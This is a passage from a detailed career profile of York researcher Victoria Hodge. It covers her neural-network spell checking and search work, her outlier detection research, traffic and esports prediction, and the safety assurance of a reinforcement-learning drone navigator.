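# Victoria Hodge: from neural-network research at York to the safety assurance of AI

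## Training at York and a doctorate on neural document search, to 2003

Victoria Hodge is a computer scientist and software developer who works on the safety of robots and other autonomous systems. The University of York lists her as a Senior Researcher (Research Fellow) in its Centre for Assuring Autonomy, part of the Department of Computer Science, and credits her with more than 70 publications. She took both her degrees at York. Before working on safety, she applied machine learning, first to document search and later to data from roads, railways, neuroscience and computer games.

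Machine learning is a way of building programs whose behaviour comes from patterns in example data instead of rules written by a programmer. A neural network is a machine learning model made of simple units joined by weighted connections, and training sets the weights. Safety assurance means producing and communicating evidence that a system's risks are acceptably low. Engineers often present that evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by documents, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and environment. Hodge's doctoral work was about finding text and did not deal with safety.

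Hodge took a BSc in computer science and then a PhD, with a studentship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder. She did her doctoral research in York's Advanced Computer Architecture Group. Its head, Jim Austin, held the university's chair of neural computation and co-wrote nearly all her early papers. Austin had begun in neurobiology, and the University of York traces his research to a fascination with the human brain. In 1999 he and Hodge co-chaired a workshop for neurobiologists and AI researchers. The group's own work was more practical. It built fast pattern-matching machines based on neural principles, and in 2000 Austin set up a company, Cybula, to sell the results.

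In her thesis, *Integrating Information Retrieval & Neural Networks* (2001), Hodge criticised the search tools of the day, many of which simply returned the documents that contained the most query words. She wanted a system that would build its own index from raw text, catch spelling mistakes in a query, and match synonyms such as "corn" and "maize". Her system, MinerTaur, has three modules, a spell checker, a thesaurus and an index from words to documents, and each query word passes through them in turn. The spell checker and the index run on the same device.

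### The correlation matrix memory

That device is the correlation matrix memory, the core of AURA (Advanced Uncertain Reasoning Architecture), York's family of pattern-matching methods. The memory is a binary neural network whose inputs, outputs and weights are all zeros and ones. *A Comparison of Standard Spell Checking Algorithms and a Novel Binary Neural Approach* (Hodge and Austin, 2003) describes the mechanism in full.

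Start with a grid of zeros that has one row for each input bit and one column for each output bit. To store a pair of patterns, an input *x* and an output *y*, write a one wherever the row's input bit and the column's output bit are both one. (Mathematicians call this pattern of ones the outer product of the two vectors.) Store the next pair in the same way and leave the existing ones alone, which amounts to combining the patterns with a logical OR. The weight in row *i* and column *j* is therefore

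*w*ᵢⱼ = 1 if some stored pair has *x*ᵢ = 1 and *y*ⱼ = 1, and 0 otherwise.

This network needs only one pass over the pairs, whereas most neural networks need many passes while their weights settle.

For recall, present an input and add up each column over the rows that the input switches on:

*s*ⱼ = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ

Every column whose total reaches a threshold then becomes a one in the output, and the rest become zeros. Only exact matches are accepted when the threshold is high, but near misses are accepted too when it is lower.

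Suppose the memory holds three words, *the*, *she* and *are*. Each input bit stands for a particular letter in a particular place, and each word has an output column to itself. After training, the rows that contain any ones look like this:

| Input bit | *the* | *she* | *are* |
|---|---|---|---|
| t in first place | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s in first place | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a in first place | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| h in second place | 1 | 1 | 0 |
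| r in second place | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| e in third place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose someone types "thr". The query activates the rows for t in first place, h in second and r in third, but the third row is empty because no stored word ends in r. The totals are 2 for *the*, 1 for *she* and 0 for *are*. No word reaches a threshold of 3, so the query is not a known word. Lowering the threshold to 2, the highest total, returns *the*.

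If the user types "he", however, the letters are one place too far left, so both of the rows they switch on are empty and every total is zero. Matching letter by letter in fixed positions works for a wrong letter but not for a missing one, so the spell checker needed an additional method.

Hodge and Austin gave each word its own output column, which uses more memory because it makes the output vectors longer. Codes that set several bits to one for each word would shorten the vectors, but the bits of different words overlap and can produce ghost matches, items that do not match the query.

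### Three ways to match a misspelling

The first of the spell checker's three measures counts the letters that are in the right place. Hodge and Austin call it Hamming distance matching, after the standard count of positions at which two strings differ. The second measure uses n-grams, which are short runs of letters. The runs are single letters for words of under four characters, pairs for words of four to six, and triples for longer words. The program slides each run along the positions of the same matrix and counts how many of the runs each stored word contains, so letters that have shifted can still count towards a match.

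The third measure is phonetic and has its own matrix. The program first applies a short list of rules that respell words by sound ("ph" becomes "f", an opening "kn" becomes "n"), then reduces each word to a four-character code in which similar-sounding letters share a symbol. The code uses fourteen symbols, compared with seven in Soundex, the classic scheme of this kind, so fewer unrelated words get the same code. The final score is the phonetic score plus the higher of the other two.

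In *A Novel Binary Spell Checker*, Hodge and Austin tested each program on 600 misspellings, nearly all from published lists and each containing one to five errors. They counted how often each program put the correct word first and how often it put the word among its first ten suggestions. In the table, edit distance ranks words by the number of single-letter changes between them, and Agrep is a faster search tool built on the same idea.

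| Program | Correct word in top ten | Correct word first | Misspelling accepted as a word | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York hybrid | 558 | 368 | 6 | 36 |
| Aspell | 558 | 429 | 6 | 36 |
| Microsoft Word 2000 | 510 | 432 | 17 | 73 |
| Microsoft Word 97 | 504 | 415 | 15 | 81 |
| Edit distance | 510 | 367 | 6 | 84 |
| Agrep | 481 | 303 | 6 | 113 |

Excluding the six misspellings already in the dictionary, the York program had the right word in its top ten 93.9 per cent of the time, level with the free spell checker Aspell, which used a much larger set of rules. On first suggestions it was well behind Aspell and both versions of Word, and only one word ahead of plain edit distance. The top ten is arguably the right measure for a search engine that shows the user a list to choose from, but it is not the right measure for automatic correction. The comparison is a little loose because Word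 and Aspell used their own dictionaries, while the other programs shared a Unix word list.

Hodge and Austin compared their program's 93.9 per cent with an average of 74 per cent for people correcting isolated words. The comparison favours the program because it was allowed ten guesses and the people only one. Its first guess was correct about 62 per cent of the time, though on a different list of errors.

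Accuracy was also lower with a larger dictionary. In the fuller 2003 paper, Hodge and Austin report that the correct word appeared in the top ten 98.5 per cent of the time with a lexicon of 7,287 words and 93 per cent with one of 45,243. Most failures involved severe misspellings, such as "invermeantial" for "environmental", or words with too many close neighbours. With the small lexicon, for example, "daly" brought up "dally" and "dale" ahead of "daily". Position matching and phonetic matching each took under a hundredth of a second on a 180 MHz processor, whatever the length of the word. The sliding n-grams took up to 1.06 seconds for a 29-letter input, which was faster than edit distance at 1.53 seconds but far slower than an ordinary n-gram search.

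### A thesaurus grown from text

Spelling correction does not help a searcher who types "corn" when the document says "maize". For that, MinerTaur needed groups of related words, and Hodge wanted to derive them from the text itself, without a human editor. In *Hierarchical Word Clustering*, Hodge and Austin (2002) start by giving every word a random vector of 90 numbers. Each time a word occurs, the program joins the vectors of seven words, the word itself and the three on either side, into one vector of 630 numbers. It then averages these vectors over all the word's occurrences, scaling down the word's own part so that its neighbours dominate. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar averages.

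TreeGCS, the clustering method that Hodge and Austin developed, then sorts these averages into a tree. It builds on Bernd Fritzke's growing cell structures, a neural network that changes size as it trains. Three linked cells start at random positions in the space of vectors. Each training vector pulls the nearest cell a little towards it, and that cell's direct neighbours by a smaller amount. The algorithm adds new cells beside those that are most often nearest to a training vector, and from time to time deletes the cell that lies furthest from its neighbours. Deletions eventually split the network into separate pieces, each of which is a cluster, and TreeGCS records each split as a branch.

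Fritzke's network produced different clusters when the same data were presented in a different order. In *Hierarchical Growing Cell Structures*, Hodge and Austin (2001) delayed deletion until the network had 90 per cent of its cells, and rotated through several orderings of the data during training. To test the rotation, they clustered 41 European countries on 47 geographical and economic measures. With only one ordering per run, the position of the large western economies varied from tree to tree. With rotation, all six runs put Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in one group, and five of the six added the Netherlands. The number of final clusters still ranged from two to five, so rotation only partly solved the problem, as Hodge and Austin acknowledge.

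The evidence for the thesaurus is weaker. Hodge and Austin clustered 51 words from economic descriptions of European countries and compared the groups with those in a published thesaurus. Their method, which used a seven-word window, matched the published thesaurus more closely than two earlier methods that used three-word windows. But the sample was very small, and the settings were those the designers judged to give the best clusters. The method also averages the different senses of a word such as "plant" into one representation. It groups words that appear in similar contexts, and these need not be synonyms. One cluster from Reuters news stories contained the seven days of the week, which are related but would be poor substitutes for one another in a search.

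### The index and the test against SMART

The index is another correlation matrix, with a row for each word and a column for each document. A query activates the rows for all its words at once. With a threshold of *M*, one pass through the matrix finds every document that contains at least *M* of those words. If *M* equals the number of words in the query, the search returns only documents that contain all of them.

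Hodge and Austin (2000), in *An evaluation of standard retrieval algorithms and a weightless neural approach*, compared this matrix with two ordinary data structures. An inverted file list, a version of which Google's early search engine used, keeps an alphabetical list of words with the documents for each. A hash table computes a word's storage location directly from its letters. The data came from the Reuters newswire collection and comprised 18,249 documents, 9,491 words and about 1.23 million links between them. Training the matrix took 98 seconds, against 1,570 for the hash table and 1,965 for the inverted list. Some queries asked for documents containing a required number of 38 common words. The matrix was the fastest of the three when that number was above about 13, and the hash table was quicker below that.

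Few people type queries of more than 13 words. In *An Evaluation of Standard Retrieval Algorithms and a Binary Neural Approach*, Hodge and Austin (2001) report that the matrix was clearly the slowest structure for looking up single words, the most common use of an index, and they recommend the hash table for that job. The matrix also took the most memory, 14.2 million bytes against 10.9 million for the inverted list. Hodge and Austin tested every structure in its plain form. Much of the inverted list's training time went on searching for the word again at each of the 1.23 million links, and a better-engineered indexer would probably have narrowed the gap in training time.

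In *An Integrated Neural IR System*, Hodge and Austin tested the whole MinerTaur system against SMART, a retrieval system from Cornell University that researchers used as a benchmark. They drew 66 queries from the topic labels on Reuters stories and counted a document as correct if its labels matched. With synonyms and word variants switched on, MinerTaur found 113 of 155 correct documents within its first 15 results per query. The better of two SMART configurations needed 50 results per query to find 117 of 164. At 50 results per query, MinerTaur found 132 of the 164 and returned fewer wrong documents, since it returned 789 documents in total to SMART's 1,654.

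In the first 15 results, MinerTaur returned a correct document for 17 queries on which the better SMART configuration returned none. On one other query, however, both SMART configurations succeeded and every version of MinerTaur failed. On two more, the synonyms and variants raised the ranking of other documents and pushed the only correct one out of the first 15.

The margin over SMART is large enough to take seriously. Still, the queries averaged fewer than three correct documents each, some had only one, and the labels came from a collection made for testing classifiers, not search. MinerTaur also relied on a person to choose which variants of a word to include (such as "engines" and "engineering" for "engine"), and in this test its designers made those choices. The thesaurus covered just 2,192 of roughly 49,000 words. Hodge and Austin expected a complete one to raise the scores further.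 It might have, but in two queries extra words had already pushed out the right answer.

York's researchers argued that these networks were fast, economical and good at finding near-matches. The University of York also records two papers from 2002 in which Michael Weeks, Hodge and Austin ran MinerTaur on purpose-built hardware cards spread over several computers to test how far it would scale. Text search has since moved instead towards learned dense representations. A neural network trained on a large amount of text turns each query and document into a list of real numbers, and the search finds the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. MinerTaur's averaged word contexts were an early, limited example of a similar idea, but its index still depended on matching words. By 2003 Hodge and her colleagues were also using the binary matrices outside text search, to speed up the classification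 of ordinary data records.

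## Outlier detection and applied machine learning, 2003 to 2021

An outlier is a data point that does not fit the rest of its data set. It might be a typing error, a payment on a stolen card or the first sign of a failing engine. In *A survey of outlier detection methodologies* (2004), Hodge and Austin drew together work that researchers had published under half a dozen names, including anomaly detection, novelty detection and exception mining. They pointed out that many of the techniques were fundamentally the same.

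How to handle an outlier depends on its cause. A clerk can correct a typing error, and an analyst can discard a reading from a faulty instrument. The record of a very tall person in a population survey should stay once somebody has checked it, because the person is real. A rotation defect in an aircraft engine or a flow problem in a pipeline should raise an alarm at once. Other uses that Hodge and Austin list include detecting fraud and network intrusion, monitoring heart activity, and finding land mines in images.

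### What the developer knows beforehand

Hodge and Austin sort the methods by how much the developer knows about the data in advance. They illustrate the choice between them with a small scatter plot adapted from a public data set on wines. Most of the points form one cluster, and five, labelled V, W, X, Y and Z, lie apart from it.

If none of the points are labelled, a program can only look for the most remote ones, an approach Hodge and Austin compare to clustering. One such method ranks the points by their distance to their *m*-th nearest neighbour. V comes first, followed by X, W, Y and Z. The analyst still has to decide where in the ranking the outliers stop, and whether to remove them and refit the model or keep them and use a robust method, whose results a few extreme values cannot change much.

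If people have already labelled past cases as normal or abnormal, a program can learn to recognise both kinds, as in ordinary classification. It needs a good spread of examples of each, and five scattered outliers are too few. A k-nearest neighbour (k-NN) classifier, for example, gives a new case the majority label among the *k* most similar stored cases. If a new point fell close to V, most of its nearest neighbours would be normal points a long way off, so the classifier would label it normal.

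A program can also learn from normal cases alone, which Hodge and Austin call novelty detection. It draws a boundary around the main cluster and flags whatever falls outside, so it catches all five points without training on any outliers. This suits machinery such as aircraft engines, because collecting examples of faults could mean deliberately damaging an engine. It can also catch a new kind of fraud that a classifier trained on old frauds might miss. But the training data must cover the full range of normal behaviour, or the program will flag harmless conditions that are missing from the data.

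The result also depends on which measurements the program compares. If it compares only values on the plot's vertical axis, V, Y and Z are extreme but W and X are not.

### The families of method

The survey also groups methods by the field they came from: statistics, neural networks or machine learning, with a further group of hybrids. One of the simplest is a statistical test by Frank Grubbs, which scores a value by its distance from the average:

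*z* = |value − mean| / standard deviation

If six sensor readings are 10, 11, 10, 12, 11 and 30, their mean is 14 and their standard deviation is about 7.9. The last reading is 2.03 standard deviations above the mean, just past the usual outlier threshold of about 1.9 for a sample this small. If the second 11 were also 30, the two high readings would raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Each would then be only 1.29 standard deviations above the mean, and the test would miss both. Robust methods avoid this by fitting their model to the bulk of the data.

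The main families have different strengths:

| Family | Examples | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based | k-NN, k-means clustering | Data with no known distribution | k-NN is slow on large data sets |
| Parametric statistics | Regression, fitting an ellipsoid | Large data sets of a known shape | Errors when the data do not have that shape |
| Semi-parametric statistics | Mixtures of bell curves, support vector machines | Complicated boundaries | Support vector machines need heavy computation |
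| Neural networks | Multi-layer perceptrons, self-organising maps | Complicated boundaries | Usually many training passes and settings to tune |
| Decision trees and rules | C4.5 | Categories and noisy data | Trees can fit the training data too closely |
| Hybrids | A classifier with a novelty detector | Covering one method's weakness with another | Extra complexity |

Many of these methods work less well when each record has many attributes, because the points spread out through a larger space and the edge of the normal region becomes harder to find.

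A multi-layer perceptron, a standard neural network made of layered units, handles cases that fall between its training examples well but cases outside their range poorly, and it may place a completely new kind of case in a familiar class. Hodge and Austin describe a remedy by Christopher Bishop, who added a second model that estimates how densely the training data cover each region of the input space. Where coverage is thin, confidence in the network's answer is low. Hodge returned to this problem in a 2025 review of out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs that differ from the training data.

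The survey's main advice is that no method suits every problem. Developers should consider the type and distribution of their data, the speed they need, and whether new records will keep arriving. They should check whether they have labels and whether these are correct. They also need to decide whether to delete outliers or keep them, and whether they want a yes-or-no answer or a score. This advice is sensible but general. Hodge and Austin did not compare the methods on the same data, so a reader could not tell how much a poor choice would affect the results.

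The survey became a standard reference. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023), a review of the field's reviews, ranks it as the second most cited, based on Google Scholar figures from January 2023. Later surveys adopted similar classifications, and some papers copied its text and images without credit. The meta-survey questions sorting methods into families, because statistical and distance-based methods are often equivalent, since a point far from its neighbours lies in a region of low density. That criticism also applies to Hodge and Austin's families. Their division by prior knowledge has lasted better, as the meta-survey lists the effect of learning conditions among the points on which surveys now agree.

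### A test of six algorithms

Hodge and Austin later compared algorithms directly in *An Evaluation of Classification and Outlier Detection Algorithms* (2018), testing six of them on ten time-series datasets, including robot sensor readings, brain signals and ozone levels. They wanted a method for systems that constantly take in new data, so they considered only algorithms that could train and classify in under five minutes.

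Three of the algorithms use decision trees, which sort a case by a series of tests on its attributes. C4.5 builds a single tree, Random Forest combines the votes of many trees, and a gradient boosting machine adds trees in sequence to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Two more use probabilities. Naive Bayes treats the attributes as independent, while a Bayesian network can allow for links between them. The sixth algorithm is k-NN.

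Hodge and Austin measured how accurately each algorithm classified all the records, and then how well it found the records in one class they had designated as outliers. The averages below cover all ten data sets, and the last column gives the result for one-hour ozone levels.

| Algorithm | Average classification accuracy | Average outlier accuracy | Data sets where best at outliers | Ozone outliers found |
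|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 83% | 62% | 3 | 9% |
| Random Forest | 83% | 68% | 4 | 0% |
| C4.5 | 80% | 60% | 2 | 18% |
| k-NN | 80% | 54% | 0 | 27% |
| Bayesian network | 73% | 79% | 0 | 82% |
| Naive Bayes | 63% | 73% | 2 | 91% |

(Gradient boosting and C4.5 tied for best on one data set.)

The two weakest classifiers had the highest averages for finding outliers. Random Forest classified 98.7 per cent of the one-hour ozone records correctly but found none of the outliers. When outliers are that rare, a program can be right nearly every time by labelling every record normal. Naive Bayes found 91 per cent of the outliers but classified only 67 per cent of the records correctly, which suggests many false alarms.

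Hodge and Austin concluded that there was no simple rule for choosing an outlier detector and recommended testing several. They suggested starting with Random Forest and gradient boosting, and adjusting them when outliers are scarce, for instance by penalising missed outliers more heavily. If missing an outlier has serious consequences, the Bayesian network seems at least as good a starting point, although it found only 18 per cent of the outliers in one data set on electrical devices.

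The test was limited because some of the "outliers" were ordinary activities, such as walking in a data set where the other activities were sedentary. Each data set was also split into training and test records only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Nearest neighbours and road traffic

k-NN came last at finding outliers in that test, but for years it had been the basis of much of Hodge's applied work. It is simple, and it can show the user the past cases behind an answer. Its drawback is speed. To find the neighbours of every record, an ordinary k-NN program compares each one with all the others, so twice as many records means roughly four times the work.

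In *A Binary Neural k-Nearest Neighbour Technique* (2005), Hodge and Austin rebuilt the k-nearest neighbour method on AURA's correlation matrix memories, the grids of zeros and ones from her doctoral work. The program divides each numerical attribute into ranges, or bins. A query activates the bins its values fall into, and the matrix returns the stored records that match best. The running time grew only in proportion to the number of records, and the program was faster and used less memory than a conventional version.

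Binning loses some detail. If each bin covers ten vehicles, the nearly equal counts of 39 and 40 fall into different bins. The York traffic software therefore used kernels, functions that score values by how close they are. Hodge and Austin (2012) compared seven ways of setting bins and found that the best choice varied with the data, so they advised trying several on each new data set.

Hodge used the method in FREEFLOW, a British traffic project with 15 partners from universities, industry and government. Adaptive traffic lights already adjusted their timings to the flow, but only gradually. When a crash or an equipment failure caused a sudden jam, control room staff had to step in, and FREEFLOW's software was meant to advise them.

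The software first uses live sensor data to detect whether a road is congested. If it is, AURA k-NN searches the historical records for the periods most like the present one, comparing both the location and severity of the congestion. It then looks up what the operators did in those periods, such as switching to a different signal plan, and scores each intervention by how much traffic conditions improved. It recommends the highest-scoring one, with an indication of confidence, and the operator decides whether to use it. The University of York's *Research Projects* page lists three sites: Park Lane and Hyde Park Corner in London, the roads around Maidstone, and York, where the aim was to keep buses punctual.

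Krishnan, Hodge and colleagues (2010) tried an early version on past data from London, using readings from detectors in the road and Transport for London's records of interventions. They described the preliminary results as encouraging. A test on old data can show whether the software finds sensible precedents, but not whether following its advice would have cleared a jam. Some jams also clear by themselves soon after an operator acts, and the scoring counts these as successes for the intervention. A live trial, with advice on some occasions and none on others, would be better evidence.

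Finding a similar period also depends on how one measures similarity. One road might carry ten cars in the first minute and none in the next nine, while a second carries all ten in the second minute and a third carries them in the tenth. Using minute-by-minute counts, the standard straight-line distance from the first road to each of the others is 14.1, even though a one-minute delay matters much less than a nine-minute one. Using running totals, the distances are 10 and 30. Mounce, Hollier and colleagues (2013), including Hodge, suggested that running totals may be the better basis for matching traffic. However, an error in the first count carries through to every later total, a problem that Hollier, Smith and colleagues (2011) studied.

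The same search can predict traffic by finding past periods like the present one and averaging what happened next. In *Short-Term Prediction of Traffic Flow Using a Binary Neural Network* (2014), Hodge, Krishnan and colleagues combined readings from several sensors with the recent history of each. Their predictor was about as accurate as other machine learning methods and quick to train and run. A 2011 conference paper on an earlier version had reported better accuracy than the other methods. The 2014 study also found that the best settings differed from one data set to another, so the predictor's speed was useful because it let the developers try many combinations.

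### Trademarks, neuroscience and railways

Hodge also worked on matching trademark images, where a computer has to pick out the shapes that a person would see. She and her colleagues asked people to draw and rank the parts they saw in a set of images, then trained programs to tell those shapes from irrelevant ones. *Inducing a Perceptual Relevance Shape Classifier* (2007) compared four types of program, and the best, a multi-layer perceptron, was 96.4 per cent accurate.

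CARMEN was an online platform where neuroscientists could store and share data and run analyses that needed a lot of computing power. Hodge worked on its data storage, security and web interface. In 2016 she and her colleagues described a new feature that linked published papers to their data and software, so that other researchers could repeat the analysis.

Hodge, O'Keefe and colleagues (2015) surveyed the use of wireless sensors to monitor railway bridges, track and trains. They concentrated on practical engineering, such as which sensors people had used and how they had connected them. Hodge also worked on NEWTON, a project that built a low-cost sensor network to detect corrosion and stress. The York team studied ways of finding anomalies in the network's readings.

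### Predictions for esports broadcasts

Esports are video games that people play competitively before an audience. Hodge and her colleagues worked mainly on Dota 2, in which two teams of five players fight each other. Action can break out in several places at once, so the broadcast's director and commentators may miss some of it.

Block, Hodge and colleagues (2018) worked with companies in the industry to develop Echo, a production tool that uses live and past match data to spot exceptional performances and turn them into on-screen graphics. Broadcasters used it at one of the largest annual Dota 2 tournaments, which had an audience of 25 million. The researchers analysed 40 hours of video, more than 46,000 chat messages and feedback from 98 viewers, and concluded that Echo had increased engagement and widened the range of stories in the broadcast. However, the viewers who used the chat or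 gave feedback may not be typical of the whole audience.

Another project predicted which team would win. There is much less data on professional matches than on amateur ones, so Hodge, Devlin and colleagues (2017) trained models on matches between players of mixed ability. These models could predict professional results with only slightly lower accuracy. In *Win Prediction in Multi-Player Esports* (2021), the same researchers made predictions during professional matches and tried their model at a major tournament. Its highest accuracy after five minutes of play was 85 per cent.

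Katona, Spick and colleagues (2019), with Hodge as a co-author, attempted the harder task of predicting which players' characters would die in the next five seconds. Their neural network had a precision (the share of warnings that were right) of 0.377 and a recall (the share of deaths it predicted) of 0.725. For every 100 deaths, it would therefore predict about 72 and give about 120 false warnings.

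The network's warnings were right 38 times in 100, so a director who cut to a player at every warning would be wrong more often than right. Deaths made up only about 1 per cent of the data, so random warnings would be right about once in 100 times. The network's warnings are therefore useful as hints to someone already watching the match, but a poor way to control the camera automatically. The designers could make the network more cautious about giving warnings, which would normally reduce false warnings but miss more deaths.

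### Posts in research and software

Hodge worked in research, software development and project management during these years. By her own account on the University of York website, she began as a researcher on projects that included FREEFLOW, CARMEN and NEWTON. She then became a research fellow and software developer for digital games, and after that a senior researcher and software developer working with data from robots. She next worked as a research project manager in York's department of theatre, film, television and interactive media, where she developed machine learning for sports data and for generating stories from it. She later became a senior software engineer working on tools for assuring the safety of autonomous systems, before returning to a research post.

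She has also worked in industry. In the University of York's *Spotlight profile* (2024), she describes software projects for monitoring industrial environments and diagnosing neurodegenerative conditions. The university lists her role in medical diagnostics as software architect.

Her work on robot data combined anomaly detection with navigation. The software looked for anomalies in the sensor readings, and a learning algorithm then guided the robot to their source.

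## The move into safety assurance, 2018 to 2024

Hodge came to safety through the robot project. A drone that chooses its own route to a gas leak can fly into a wall or a person, so its developers have to work out how to show that it is safe. York had just acquired a programme for this kind of research, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP). The university and Lloyd's Register Foundation, an international charity, launched it in July 2018, and it paid for studies and published free guidance on the safety of robots and other autonomous systems. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) succeeded it in April 2024, with the same two partners. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* puts the grant at £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028.

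Hodge wrote her first paper on safety with two York colleagues, Richard Hawkins and Rob Alexander. Hawkins co-wrote AMLAS and SACE, the university's guides to building safety cases for machine learning components and for whole autonomous systems, respectively. Alexander, who also co-wrote SACE, works on situation coverage, which measures how many of the defined kinds of situation a system has met in testing.

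In *Deep reinforcement learning for drone navigation using sensor data*, Hodge, Hawkins and Alexander (2020) described a program that guides a drone to the source of an abnormal sensor reading, and considered what it would take to show that the program was safe. They submitted the paper in November 2019, and it appeared online in June 2020 and in a journal issue in 2021. Innovate UK, a government agency, and Digital Creativity Labs, a publicly funded research centre, supported the project, while the AAIP paid for the assurance work. Hodge seems to have entered the field by adding a safety analysis to a separately funded machine learning project.

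### Teaching a drone to find its way

The program recommends a direction, like the sat-nav in a car, and a human pilot or an autopilot flies the drone. It starts once separate software has detected an anomaly, such as a gas reading well above the background level. The design has eight sensors in an octagon under the drone, and the one with the most abnormal reading shows which way to head.

The drone has no map of the whole area, which a standard route planner such as A* needs. A drone using A* would have to fly down dead ends to discover them. Hodge and colleagues wanted a navigator that could work from what the drone senses around it. They simplified the world to a flat grid of squares with one target and randomly placed obstacles. At each step the program receives six numbers. Four describe the squares to the north, east, south and west, and two give the distances to the target along each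 axis, divided by the larger of the two. A target 12 squares away on one axis and 6 on the other gives 1 and 0.5, and so does one at 24 and 12, so the same program can work on grids of different sizes.

It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. Reaching the target earns 1 point, hitting an obstacle loses 1, and every move costs a small fraction of a point. The program's policy is a set of probabilities for the four possible moves, given the six inputs. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy after each batch of attempts by maximising the average of

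min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

Here *A* is how much better a move turned out than expected, and *r* is the move's new probability divided by its old one. The clip function holds *r* between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Hodge and colleagues set ε to 0.2, so if a good move had a probability of 0.5, raising it above 0.6 in that update brings no further gain. Small steps make it less likely that a few lucky attempts will spoil a policy that already works.

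A program that trained with one obstacle flew straight to the target but had difficulty when obstacles joined up into larger shapes, while one that began with 32 obstacles learned to wander even when the way was clear. The researchers therefore used a curriculum, starting with one obstacle on a 16 by 16 grid and moving on to 4, 8, 16 and 32. They extended a lesson if the average reward was still rising.

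Dead ends were another problem because the basic program reacts only to its current inputs. Inside a U-shaped obstacle, it steps back and forth indefinitely. Hodge and colleagues added a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next, and tried memories of 8 and 16 steps. Memory slowed learning in the first lesson, where the program needed 50,000 training iterations to reach an average reward of 0.9 without it, 150,000 with the 8-step memory and 240,000 with the 16-step memory.

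They compared the three versions with a simple rule that uses the distances to head for the target and picks a free direction at random when an obstacle blocks the way. Each had 2,000 attempts at each setting, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The table shows how many attempts reached the target.

| Grid | Obstacles | Simple rule | PPO, no memory | PPO, 8 steps | PPO, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
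| 32 × 32 | 32 | 1,986 | 1,993 | 1,994 | 1,985 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 1,946 | 1,988 | 1,992 | 1,961 |
| 32 × 32 | 128 | 1,717 | 1,930 | 1,961 | 1,944 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 1,100 | 1,346 | 1,739 | 1,866 |
| 64 × 64 | 64 | 1,997 | 1,994 | 1,992 | 1,944 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 1,981 | 1,984 | 1,970 | 1,892 |
| 64 × 64 | 256 | 1,873 | 1,968 | 1,950 | 1,811 |
| 64 × 64 | 512 | 1,504 | 1,857 | 1,858 | 1,755 |

Memory made the biggest difference on the most crowded grid, where obstacles filled a quarter of the squares and the success rate rose from 67 per cent without memory to 93 per cent with the longer memory. The simple rule did best on the nearly empty 64 by 64 grid, and the longer memory came last on three of the four large grids. Hodge and colleagues recommend the eight-step version for general use, the 16-step version for very crowded places and the simple rule for open ones. Following this advice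 requires knowing in advance how crowded the place is, which may be difficult in a collapsed building.

### The safety analysis

The researchers used functional failure analysis to find out what could go wrong. In this method, an analyst considers what would happen if a system did not perform each of its functions, performed it at the wrong time or performed it incorrectly. Failures in choosing a direction, moving or avoiding obstacles could each lead to a collision. From the first, the researchers derived a requirement that the navigator must never plan a move that leads to a collision. The results are elementary, as the researchers say, but the same checklist can reveal failures in a more complicated system that engineers would otherwise overlook.

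A safety case would then need evidence about the training, the trained model and the complete drone. There are about 5 × 10⁴⁰ ways to place 32 obstacles on a 16 by 16 grid, too many to test. Hodge and colleagues argue that variety matters as much as quantity, since a thousand nearly identical runs are worth less than one run in a new kind of situation. They relied on random layouts for variety, and admitted that it was hard to judge whether one set of 2,000 was better than another. Situation coverage offers a way to compare sets by the number of kinds of situation they include.

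They also note that the simulation has no wind or faulty sensors, treats all obstacles as equally dangerous, and never has more than one anomaly. With two gas leaks, a real drone might swing back and forth between them. Poor ventilation could let gas collect far from the leak and send the drone to the wrong place.

According to the paper, the training met the requirement never to plan a collision. The test results do not support so strong a claim, because some failed runs ended in crashes. On some larger grids, the versions without memory got stuck more often but crashed less, so the version that finds the target most often is not necessarily the safest. The reward system also treats a collision as a penalty to weigh against reaching the target, rather than forbidding it. A real drone would have a separate collision avoidance system that could override a bad recommendation. That would make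 the navigator's mistakes less dangerous, but the safety case would then depend heavily on a system that the study did not test.

### What York's guidance asks of developers

York published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) eight months after the drone paper went online. It sets out six stages. The developer works out what the machine learning component must do to keep the whole system safe, turns this into requirements for the model, specifies and checks the data, trains the model, verifies it, and tests it again inside the system. For example, if a self-driving car must identify pedestrians from 50 metres before a crossing, the model might have to draw a box around each person no more than 10 per cent larger than necessary. Each stage ends with a template argument, which the developer fills in with evidence.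 *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, first issued in 2022, covers the whole system. In the current edition (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), the developer defines where and how the system will operate, identifies hazardous scenarios, specifies safe behaviour and carries those requirements down through the design. The developer must also plan for component failures and for operation outside the intended conditions, and verify the result. Hodge is not an author of either guide.

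AMLAS concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. The drone navigator had no such set because it produced its own data as it moved around the grid. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, including Hawkins, adapted the guidance to reinforcement learning. They replace the data sets with plans for training, testing and verification, and apply AMLAS's data standards to the simulator. They also assess sequences of moves, since a single move may be harmless or dangerous depending on what follows. Their example is a vehicle that, much like Hodge's drone, has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. It must succeed with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Developers can check requirements like these with a finite number of tests,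 which they cannot do for a requirement that something must never happen.

### Keeping factory vehicles out of danger zones

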